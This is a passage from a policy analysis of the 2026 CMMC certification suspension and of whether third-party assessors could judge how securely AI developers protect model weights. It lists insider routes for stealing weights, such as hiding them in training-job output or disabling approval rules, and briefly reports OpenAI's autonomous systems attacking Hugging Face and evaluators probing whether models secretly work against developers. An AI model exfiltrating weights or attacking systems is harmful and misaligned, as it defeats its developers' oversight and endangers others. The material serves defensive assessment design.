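There doesn't seem to be a government figure for waiting times. Fractional CISO, a security consultancy that could profit from contractors' compliance problems, says in *Three Ways to Fix CMMC For Small Businesses* (2026) that contractors wait months for a place on an assessor's calendar. If that is typical, some C3PAOs must have been much busier than the average of one certificate a month suggests. Part of the delay came from the government's rules. The Cyber AB reports that assessors' Tier 3 background investigations take several months and have kept trained people from starting work.

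### What certification costs

Cost estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different things. The government's numbers come from the final rule and from the SBA. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), an alert by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds estimates of the cost of implementing the 110 requirements.

| Expense | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
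| One C3PAO assessment | $104,670 to $117,768 | Final rule, reported by Pillsbury |
| The assessor's fee alone | $30,000 to $75,000 | Fractional CISO |
| First year of Level 2 compliance for a small contractor | $50,000 to $200,000 | Fractional CISO |
| First-year security work | $148,200 for a small business, $543,400 for a larger one | Fuentes and colleagues |
| Total for a small business that needs a C3PAO | Up to about $593,800 | SBA |
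| Total for a small business that assesses itself | About $388,600 | SBA |

The final rule's estimate for an assessment may be higher than the consultancy's because it includes some of the contractor's own costs. If all 76,000 contractors bought an assessment, the market would be worth $8 billion to $9 billion every three years at the government's estimate, or $2.3 billion to $5.7 billion at the consultancy's. The 2,000 certificates issued by August 2026 account for only about $60 million to $150 million in fees. Firms that became C3PAOs were therefore counting on a much larger market than the one they had so far.

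The suspension saves a typical small contractor little, by SBA's own figures, because a company that assesses itself would still face about 65 percent of the cost of one that hires a C3PAO. GAO notes that the Pentagon has required contractors to apply the 110 requirements since 2016, so a company that was already complying would have done much of this work before CMMC began. A company that had ignored the requirements would face the full cost at once, and might reasonably blame CMMC, which was about to reveal its noncompliance.

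The Cyber AB agrees that security, not certification, is the largest expense. It had to meet the same 110 requirements for its own DIBCAC assessment, and says this would have been extremely difficult without an outside security provider. It also paid for a mock assessment and for Microsoft's GCC High, which it calls "extremely expensive".

The Cyber AB still argues that small businesses can manage, because about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses and have passed. This isn't a very fair comparison, because C3PAOs are mostly computer and security companies that already employ people who understand the requirements, while a 40-person machine shop would have to hire them.

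### What the Pentagon suspended

The Pentagon had intended to make Level 2 certification by a C3PAO a condition of winning applicable contracts from November 10, 2026. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended that phase and every later one, including the government assessments at Level 3. In a second memo, the office of Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition, told contracting officers to remove the requirements from open solicitations. The officers are to remove them from existing contracts before the next option period or during the next scheduled administrative change.

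Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, report their own scores, have a senior official affirm compliance every year and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon said in its announcement of the suspension, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), that it would enforce the requirements through self-assessments and selected government assessments. If a contract already requires a C3PAO certificate, the contractor remains bound by that term until the contracting officer changes it.

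Sources disagree about whether program managers can still ask for a C3PAO. Fuentes and colleagues wrote in July that they could, at their discretion. But the Department of War says on its CMMC page that the program may require only self-assessments while it is on hold. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), another law firm's reading of the memos, agrees with the department.

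### The reasons it gave

Davies told reporters that there were too few assessors to finish the necessary evaluations by November, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). MeriTalk reported that she blamed "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", costs and complicated timelines for pushing small businesses out of defense work. Duffey said companies couldn't build quickly if they were "drowning in peacetime paperwork". *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CSIS, concluded that the effect on small businesses was the main reason for the suspension.

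The evidence that companies were leaving is weak. Davies cited SBA's reports, and SBA based its announcement largely on what manufacturers had told it during a national tour and through a complaints hotline. SBA said many firms had left or were considering leaving, but didn't give a number for either group. Companies that threaten to leave may stay once the rule takes effect, so reports that firms were considering it are weak evidence of how many suppliers the Pentagon would have lost.

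GAO warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and the department agreed to make one. Four months later, it instead addressed the shortage by suspending the certification requirement, which removed the demand for third-party assessments. The department is not granting waivers during the review, although it had offered them as its answer to GAO's concerns.

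Shortly before the suspension, Congress was considering a less drastic remedy, according to Pillsbury. A proposed provision in the annual defense bill would have created a $50 million grant program to help small and nontraditional contractors pay for C3PAO assessments. At the final rule's cost estimates, $50 million would pay in full for fewer than 500 assessments. Even at $30,000 each, it would pay for fewer than 1,700, so the program would have helped only a small share of the contractors who needed certificates.

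Groups representing buyers and sellers mostly welcomed the pause. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, agreed that the shortage of C3PAOs was driving up prices. It asked the Pentagon to hold public meetings and weigh cybersecurity risks against the cost to industry.

### The reform task force

Davies gave a new CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the whole program. To inform the review, the Pentagon published seven questions for industry, which the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) reproduced. It asked companies to name their five worst costs or burdens, the controls that reduced risk the most, and those that cost the most for the least benefit. It also asked whether self-assessments had improved companies' security or were only for compliance. The questions did not cover how accurate C3PAOs' assessments had been.

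The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses by the August 14 deadline, some from groups representing many companies. Davies said in September that the responses ran to over 10,000 pages and that people, not AI, were reading them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The department had also held meetings around the country that drew more than 3,000 people.

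Davies said that more than half of the respondents favored pausing the requirement and seeking some reform, which falls short of abolishing it. Companies that found CMMC expensive had more reason to respond than those that had no trouble with it, so the share could be lower among contractors as a whole.

Respondents' proposals went well beyond whether to keep or drop C3PAOs. For example, PreVeil, which sells compliance tools to contractors, wanted DIBCAC to centrally review 3PAOs' findings on cloud services twice a year, so that contractors would no longer each need a copy of the cloud provider's full security file. Others complained that the Pentagon labels CUI inconsistently, so contractors can't tell which information they have to protect. A contractor that doesn't know where its CUI is can't correctly draw the boundary of an assessment, regardless of who conducts it.

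The 60 days ended in September. On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced since then whether mandatory C3PAO certification will return, and only self-assessments were in force on November 10.

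A lasting change would probably require a new rule. The Cyber AB also expects one, and warns that the assessment industry, which waited three years for the current rule, wouldn't survive another long wait. The Cyber AB wants existing certificates to keep their value in the meantime.

### Does a certificate show enough?

Apart from cost, Davies mainly criticizes certification because an assessor checks a company at one point in time while its security keeps changing. A contractor could pass in January and disconnect its logging system in March, and the next C3PAO might not arrive for almost three years. Davies wants checks that keep up with the threat. She also points out that CMMC focuses on protecting data and does little to keep a factory's machines running during an attack.

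These are reasonable complaints about C3PAO certification, but they apply at least as much to the self-assessments that replaced it. Contractors also assess themselves at Level 2 only once every three years, and the annual affirmation involves no new test. The suspension therefore removes the outside check without making assessment any more continuous.

The Cyber AB accepts some of the criticism. It says that contractors have to buy another complete assessment whenever they make a significant change to their networks, which discourages improvements. It proposes letting C3PAOs monitor companies continuously and assess only what has changed. It also supports affordable penetration testing, which would show more directly than a policy review whether defenses work.

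The Cyber AB maintains that "there is absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" because the Pentagon tried self-assessment and it failed. It says DIBCAC does good work but could never grow large enough to inspect the whole defense industry. The Cyber AB earns fees from C3PAOs and would have little purpose without them, so its certainty deserves some skepticism. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, also argued against loosening the standard.

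Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that C3PAO assessments had also uncovered companies' unknowing violations of export controls on military technology. They point out that without an outside record of compliance, the executive who signs the annual affirmation bears more of the legal risk.

### How accurate are companies' own scores?

The best evidence would be a comparison of the scores companies gave themselves with the scores DIBCAC later gave them. The Pentagon should have many such pairs, since companies report their scores to it and DIBCAC works for it, but it doesn't appear to have published a systematic comparison. The Cyber AB refers in its letter to "empirical evidence" that self-assessment doesn't work, but the letter includes none.

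Most of the public evidence suggests that contractors fell short of security requirements or overstated their compliance. The DoD inspector general found in 2019 that contractors weren't consistently meeting the requirements for CUI, which led the Pentagon to create CMMC. MORSECORP reported a score 246 points higher than the one its consultant calculated. Fuentes and colleagues mention a separate $875,000 settlement over false scores and missing security measures.

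ManufacturingTomorrow's *The CMMC Readiness Gap* (2026) reports on more than 60 reviews by SSE, a company that prepares manufacturers for CMMC. On average, its clients had greatly overestimated how close they were to compliance. SSE has an interest in finding gaps it can help close, and companies that ask for such a review may already suspect a problem. Companies in settlements are even less typical, because the government had a reason to pursue them. Neither the reviews nor the settlements give a rate for contractors in general.

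The Cyber AB's account of its own self-assessments is more useful than its general claims. It says they were less rigorous than the mock assessment and the DIBCAC assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report a fault to their bosses may seem to be reporting their own failure. This could plausibly lead companies to overstate their results even if they had no intention of deceiving the government. C3PAOs also have a conflict of interest because the contractor pays them, but at least they didn't set up the system they are judging.

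C3PAOs are therefore probably more accurate on average, but nobody has published re-tests of their assessments either, so how much more accurate is unknown. DIBCAC could find out by assessing random samples of self-assessed and certified companies. If, for example, it assessed 100 of each and found that half of the self-assessed companies and 30 percent of the certified ones fell short of their reported scores, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

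The comparison will get harder to interpret during the suspension because certification is now mostly voluntary, and a company that pays for a certificate it doesn't need probably already takes security more seriously. DIBCAC could adjust for this by also comparing both groups' earlier self-reported scores.

### Could the shortage lower quality?

A shortage could make assessments worse by encouraging assessors to rush. If a C3PAO has a long waiting list and charges a fixed fee, each day it saves on one client lets it start the next one sooner. It could save time by checking five accounts instead of 30, accepting a screenshot instead of a demonstration, or giving the internal reviewer an afternoon instead of two days. The client wants the certificate before a bid, so it is unlikely to complain.

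Rapid growth could also be a problem, since new firms and assessors have less experience with difficult cases. There is pressure to speed up that growth by relaxing the rules. The Cyber AB wants to replace the Tier 3 investigations with commercial background checks and to let one lead assessor do an assessment alone, with a second person for quality review. Using two people per assessment instead of three would let the same workforce do up to 50% more assessments. That may be sensible for a small company with a simple network, but it would remove the only colleague who sees the evidence at the same time as the lead and can point out a misreading.

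When assessors are scarce, a contractor can't easily find another one, and a C3PAO with a full calendar can fail a client and lose its business without much harm. Scarcity might make assessors stricter, or at least less afraid of their clients. But it also gives them less reason to build a reputation for careful work, because contractors will take whichever firm has an opening.

None of these effects has been publicly documented in CMMC. The usual complaints are about higher prices and long waits, and neither GAO nor SBA reported that C3PAOs were doing worse work because they were busy. The inspector general's audit came too early to show this.

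The suspension could now turn a shortage of assessors into a surplus. More than 110 firms have paid for training, staff and a secure network of their own, and most of their expected customers no longer have to hire them. Failing a client would cost a small C3PAO with only a few clients left much more than it did when contractors were waiting for assessments.

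## Could these assessors judge an AI developer's security?

3PAOs and C3PAOs could probably check an AI developer's ordinary security, such as its logins, its logs and how fast it fixes known software flaws. They are much less prepared to judge whether a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee could steal the developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

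### What the assessor would have to judge

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the nonprofit research organization RAND, identifies about 38 distinct ways to steal an AI developer's model weights. In most cases a developer is in trouble if it is vulnerable to even one of these methods, so good network defenses don't make up for an employee whom a spy can bribe. About a dozen of the methods are probably feasible only for states.

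The report sorts defenses into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and SL1 covers only amateurs. RAND lists these assessments and tests, among many other measures, for the higher levels:

| Level | Attackers | Assessments and tests |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Outside reviews |
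| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Measures from NIST SP 800-171; attacks by an elite outside team, including as an insider |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | FedRAMP High; actual attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Active search for unknown flaws; protection equal to that for Top Secret information |

The catalogues that FedRAMP and CMMC assessors use are relevant to an AI developer's security, but they cover only a small part of what an assessor would need to check. FedRAMP High is one of about 40 items that SL4 adds.

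Nevo and colleagues didn't mean the levels to be a standard, so an assessor couldn't simply certify a developer at SL4. The experts they consulted disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3's measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

Others have since tried to write more precise requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, mainly for facilities, hardware and staff that take years to arrange. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip providers and national security leaders, are working on a standard for the same level. NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI systems,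 including their weights. NIST's (2026) outline for predictive AI starts from the moderate set of controls, which is well short of what RAND recommends for defending against states.

Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have few resources. If so, defenses that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may no longer stop one, and an assessor would have to keep adjusting the tests.

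### Which AI products have gone through FedRAMP

AI companies already use FedRAMP to sell their products to federal agencies. Will gives the status of several in early November 2026:

| Company | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, fully under the 2026 rules |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Class C, pilot version |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Class B, pilot version |
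| Anthropic | Not specified | In process |

Perplexity's certification lets the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture use its web search and question-answering tools. Will doesn't name the firms that assessed any of these products. FedRAMP recognizes 3PAOs to assess services in Classes B and C, so they presumably assessed the three certified products.

The certifications are about keeping federal data safe inside a product, so they aren't evidence that the company could stop someone from stealing its most advanced model. No AI developer appears to have published a 3PAO's or C3PAO's conclusions about whether it could prevent such a theft.

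Even for their usual purpose, assessments of AI products may be getting too little government scrutiny. Companies have offered agencies AI tools at nominal prices, such as $1 for ChatGPT and 42 cents for xAI's Grok, which encourages agencies to adopt them quickly. ProPublica argues that assessors now matter more because FedRAMP has so few staff left, and former employees described the program as little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration replied that FedRAMP has "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms". If an AI tool spreads through the government before anyone examines it properly, it could be as hard for FedRAMP to reject as GCC High was.

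### Would the assessment include the training cluster?

Under the current rules, these assessors probably could not judge an AI developer's security. A FedRAMP assessor examines the cloud service that agencies use. A developer's own weights ordinarily aren't CUI, so if the developer kept its CUI on a separate network, a CMMC assessor could certify the developer without examining a training cluster, the large group of linked computers that produces the weights.

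Take a developer that sells a chatbot to agencies and keeps copies of its weights in several places:

| Location of the weights | Likely to be in the FedRAMP assessment? |
|---|---|
| Servers that answer agencies' questions | Yes, or in the assessment of a cloud service they run on |
| Servers for commercial customers | Only if agencies share them |
| Training cluster | No |
| Researchers' computers | No |
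| Copies of unreleased models | No |

A thief would look for the worst-protected copy of a model's weights, and unreleased models may be the most valuable. RAND warns that a thief can steal a well-defended developer's weights if less secure copies exist elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers' laptops and other hardware sometimes still hold weights, although developers will probably move them into data centers.

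This problem would be the easiest to fix on paper. A government program could define the boundary as every system that holds a copy of the weights or could be used to reach one. The assessment would then include the training cluster, the backups, the software that controls access and probably some equipment owned by outside cloud companies. It would be far bigger than a normal FedRAMP assessment, and the assessor would have to look for copies itself instead of relying on the developer's inventory.

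Besides model weights, attackers can steal the methods developers use to make AI models better, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to do so. Some of the developers' methods are simple enough for an employee to reveal in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible, and an assessor can't draw a boundary around what employees remember. An assessor who found the weights well protected would therefore still not know whether a rival could learn how to build a similar model.

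### Can they test defenses against a state?

A 3PAO's team includes a penetration tester, and FedRAMP has proposed requiring that tester to have at least two years' experience. A C3PAO's team doesn't have to include one. For SL3, RAND recommends testing by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code. For SL4, it recommends that the developer's own security staff be able to find unreported software flaws and that its testers have experience with intelligence agencies.

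These skills are different from those needed to check a control. An assessor with a catalogue looks for evidence that the company meets each requirement, whereas an attacker looks for any way to reach the weights, including ways that no requirement mentions. DIBCAC's trained assessors disagreed with auditors about something as basic as inactive accounts, so there is little reason to expect consistent judgments about unfamiliar hardware in a training cluster.

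Some assessment firms may have excellent attackers on staff, and others could hire them, but accreditation wouldn't reveal which firms have them. A program could find out with a practical test modeled on FedRAMP's. It could build a small imitation of a developer's network, place a dummy model inside, hide several ways to copy the model, and count how many each team found. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point about evaluators of AI models, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

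### Can an assessor make the developer cooperate?

A private assessor can only pressure a developer by withholding a good result, because it has no power to search a building or demand a document. That pressure works only if the developer needs the result. An AI developer that hires a C3PAO voluntarily could end the assessment and lose only the fee.

Even a formal requirement may not make a developer disclose enough. Microsoft needed FedRAMP's authorization for GCC High and still never provided the diagrams. A leading AI developer could have similar bargaining power once agencies depend on its models. It also has a better excuse for secrecy, because details about how it protects its weights would help a thief. At SL4, RAND recommends that developers restrict sensitive details of the system that protects the weights.

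Secrecy is a limited excuse for withholding evidence, because a developer can show an assessor secret documents on its own premises and computers without letting copies leave. If the developer still refuses, the assessor should record the claim as unverified and name the missing evidence. A government that wanted assessments to matter would have to penalize that result, for example by not buying the model.

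### Would a few rich clients make the payment problem worse?

An assessor that specialized in frontier AI developers (those with the most advanced models) would probably have a stronger incentive to be lenient, because it would have very few possible clients to lose. In the earlier invented example, leniency was worth 40 percent of the future profit from a client. If all clients are equally valuable and the firm loses every one of them when caught, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of being caught is below 40 percent divided by the number of clients.

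| Clients | Chance of being caught above which leniency stops paying |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 2 | 20% |

The 5 percent risk from the hypothetical program of random re-checks would deter a firm only if it had more than eight such clients, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. A large audit firm with other business would have more to lose, but it might also hope to sell the developer consulting or software.

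AI companies already face this problem with the people who evaluate their models. Anthropic plans to pay the consulting company Accenture for evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

The small number of developers also makes a solution more affordable. If there were ten frontier developers and a very thorough assessment cost $5 million, assessing all of them every year would cost $50 million. A government could pay that itself, or charge the developers a fixed fee and choose the assessors, as in the Gujarat experiment.

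### Testing one claim about the weights

Suppose a developer claims that no single employee can copy the weights of its best model. The assessor would first have to settle what the claim means. "Employee" should include contractors, administrators and AI agents that run with an employee's permissions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face that year, which is why agents belong on the list. "Weights" should include backups and the unfinished versions that developers save during training. "Copy" should include taking the weights out a little at a time.

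Suppose an AI developer's policy requires two people to approve any transfer of model weights. A control assessment would combine examination, interviews and testing. The assessor reads the policy, checks the list of people with access, and asks the administrators how approval works. The assessor then looks at 20 past transfers, finds two approvals for each, and tries to start a transfer from an ordinary account, which the system blocks. On this evidence, most assessors would probably mark the control as met.

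But the assessor has tested only the official way to move the weights. An employee who wanted to steal them would try others:

| Possible route | What a control assessment might examine | What an attacker would try |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one's own request | Past transfers with two approvals | Create a second account and approve the request from it |
| Changing the rule | The list of administrators | Turn off the approval requirement, copy the weights and turn it back on |
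| Using a training job | Which researchers may run jobs | Write a job that reads the weights and hides pieces of them in its ordinary output |
| Finding another copy | The developer's inventory | Search old backups and experimental systems |
| Changing the software | The policy on reviewing code | Slip a small change past a hurried reviewer |

A careful control assessor could catch several of these, particularly the first two. The training job is harder to catch, because the researcher has a legitimate reason to read the weights and each permission may be correct on its own.

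Limits on how fast data can leave the system would help against that route. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, or two terabytes altogether. A thief who used all the available capacity would need this long:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the whole model |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
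| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would also cut the copying time to a quarter. The assessor should therefore measure the real limit and ask whether anyone would notice unusual traffic before the copy was complete. At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing such limits in hardware so that an employee can't remove them by changing software. Its experts argued heatedly about this measure, which some considered extremely useful and others thought was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

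For an adversarial test, the developer could place a dummy file next to the real weights, with the same size and protections. It would give a tester a normal researcher's laptop and account, and several weeks to get the file out. Only one or two senior people would know about the test. A second tester could start with an administrator's account. The report should record how far each tester got, which alarms went off and how long the security staff took to respond.

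If a tester succeeds, the claim is false, but how strongly a failure supports the claim depends on how good the tester was. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some route exists. If a team that finds existing routes 70 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 23 percent. If the team finds them only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 44 percent. If a second, independent team with the 70 percent rate also found nothing, the 23 percent would fall to about 8 percent.

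Even if the claim is true, it covers only part of the threat. Two employees could work together, a state could bribe both of them, and hackers could take over two accounts or exploit a flaw to bypass the approval system.

### What embedded evaluators do

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the arrangement to having supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators often get information that a normal client might keep from a 3PAO, but most of them study how AI models behave, not whether someone could steal the models.

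Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR has six people there, and EconoTimes reports that they work with company equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

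OpenAI chose four organizations to assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended), according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Main subject | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like access; some redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and model safeguards | Anthropic pays; access comparable to an employee's |
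| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in one large training run, and monitoring | Access to records and saved versions from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment; no publication about internal-only models |

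The terms vary more than this table can show. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI provides computing power and equipment and must approve the staff. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused, and its full, unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain its conditions and limits as essential.

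*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell the public when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. With a similar right, the assessors in the GCC High case, who reportedly told only FedRAMP that important evidence was missing, could have told every agency.

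Critics think OpenAI has offered much less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. A security assessor would also need to talk to employees, since they often know about undocumented shortcuts.

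Evaluators' funding and independence also remain in dispute. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, and that nobody has settled how to fund such work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. So an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on its goodwill for access.

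None of these arrangements appears to include a full test of whether someone could steal the weights. The nearest precedent is a three-week exercise in which a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This is useful evidence that a skilled outsider can find faults the company has missed, but the exercise covered only part of those systems.

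### What government assessors could add

Government assessors don't depend on a developer for their fees or their next job. They could also learn from intelligence agencies how foreign hackers work, which private firms may have no lawful way to find out. RAND expected a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5.

DIBCAC is the obvious comparison, but it has assessed contractors that hold CUI, and the Pentagon has suspended the Level 3 assessments that require penetration testing. DIBCAC doesn't appear to have assessed how any AI developer protects its model weights. It would need different staff to do so, and AI companies could probably pay those people much more.

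The government has its own conflict of interest, because an agency that already relies on a developer's model may not want to hear that the developer is insecure. The assessors would be more credible if they reported to an office that doesn't buy or use the models.

### The case for the existing market

The best argument for using 3PAOs and C3PAOs is that they already exist and know how to run an assessment. They can draw a boundary, choose a sample, keep evidence in order and write findings that others can follow. Embedded evaluators are still working out many of these procedures. 3PAOs will also find much of the future work familiar, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and NIST's AI project both build on SP 800-53.

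Basic controls matter even against state attackers. The experts Nevo and colleagues consulted agreed overwhelmingly that developers need modern, well-implemented security foundations. If a company doesn't know who has access to its weights, there is little point in paying an elite team to look for exotic flaws, because an ordinary assessor could find the basic problem for much less money.

Existing assessors also work under stronger legal controls. FedRAMP and CMMC have conflict-of-interest rules, review foreign ownership and can remove a bad firm. A developer that makes false security promises in a government contract risks a False Claims Act case, a risk it wouldn't face for promises made only to the public.

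C3PAOs must also show the government that their own computers are secure. This matters because attackers would want a report on how to steal a developer's weights. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up charges, and others later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A C3PAO that passed DIBCAC's assessment could suffer the same kind of attack, and the 110 requirements wouldn't be enough to stop a leading state, but an outside body would at least have checked the firm's security.

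### The case against it

The main danger is that people would see a familiar certificate and believe a developer's weights are safe when nobody has tested this by trying to steal them. An investor or official may see "FedRAMP certified" and not realize that the assessment excluded the training cluster. A larger market of assessors wouldn't solve this, and CMMC already struggled to find enough assessors for its ordinary work.

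*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing AI developers, because they don't make standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly check. Cotra is mainly concerned with losing control of AI, and researchers don't agree on how to measure that danger. Theft is easier to test, since a tester either gets a dummy file out or doesn't. But the objection still applies to a broad claim such as "our weights are safe from states", because experts disagree so much about what SL4 and SL5 require.

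An annual visit may also come at the wrong time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, during training and internal use. The risk of theft also arises before release, since a developer could hold a valuable model for months, move it between clusters and give new people access before the assessor returns.

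It would make sense for a 3PAO or C3PAO to check the basic controls across every system that holds the weights, and for a separate team with proven attackers to try to steal a dummy model several times a year. Neither the developer nor the firm that checked the controls should choose the attackers. Readers would need both reports, because a developer could have excellent records for every control and still lose the dummy model quickly.
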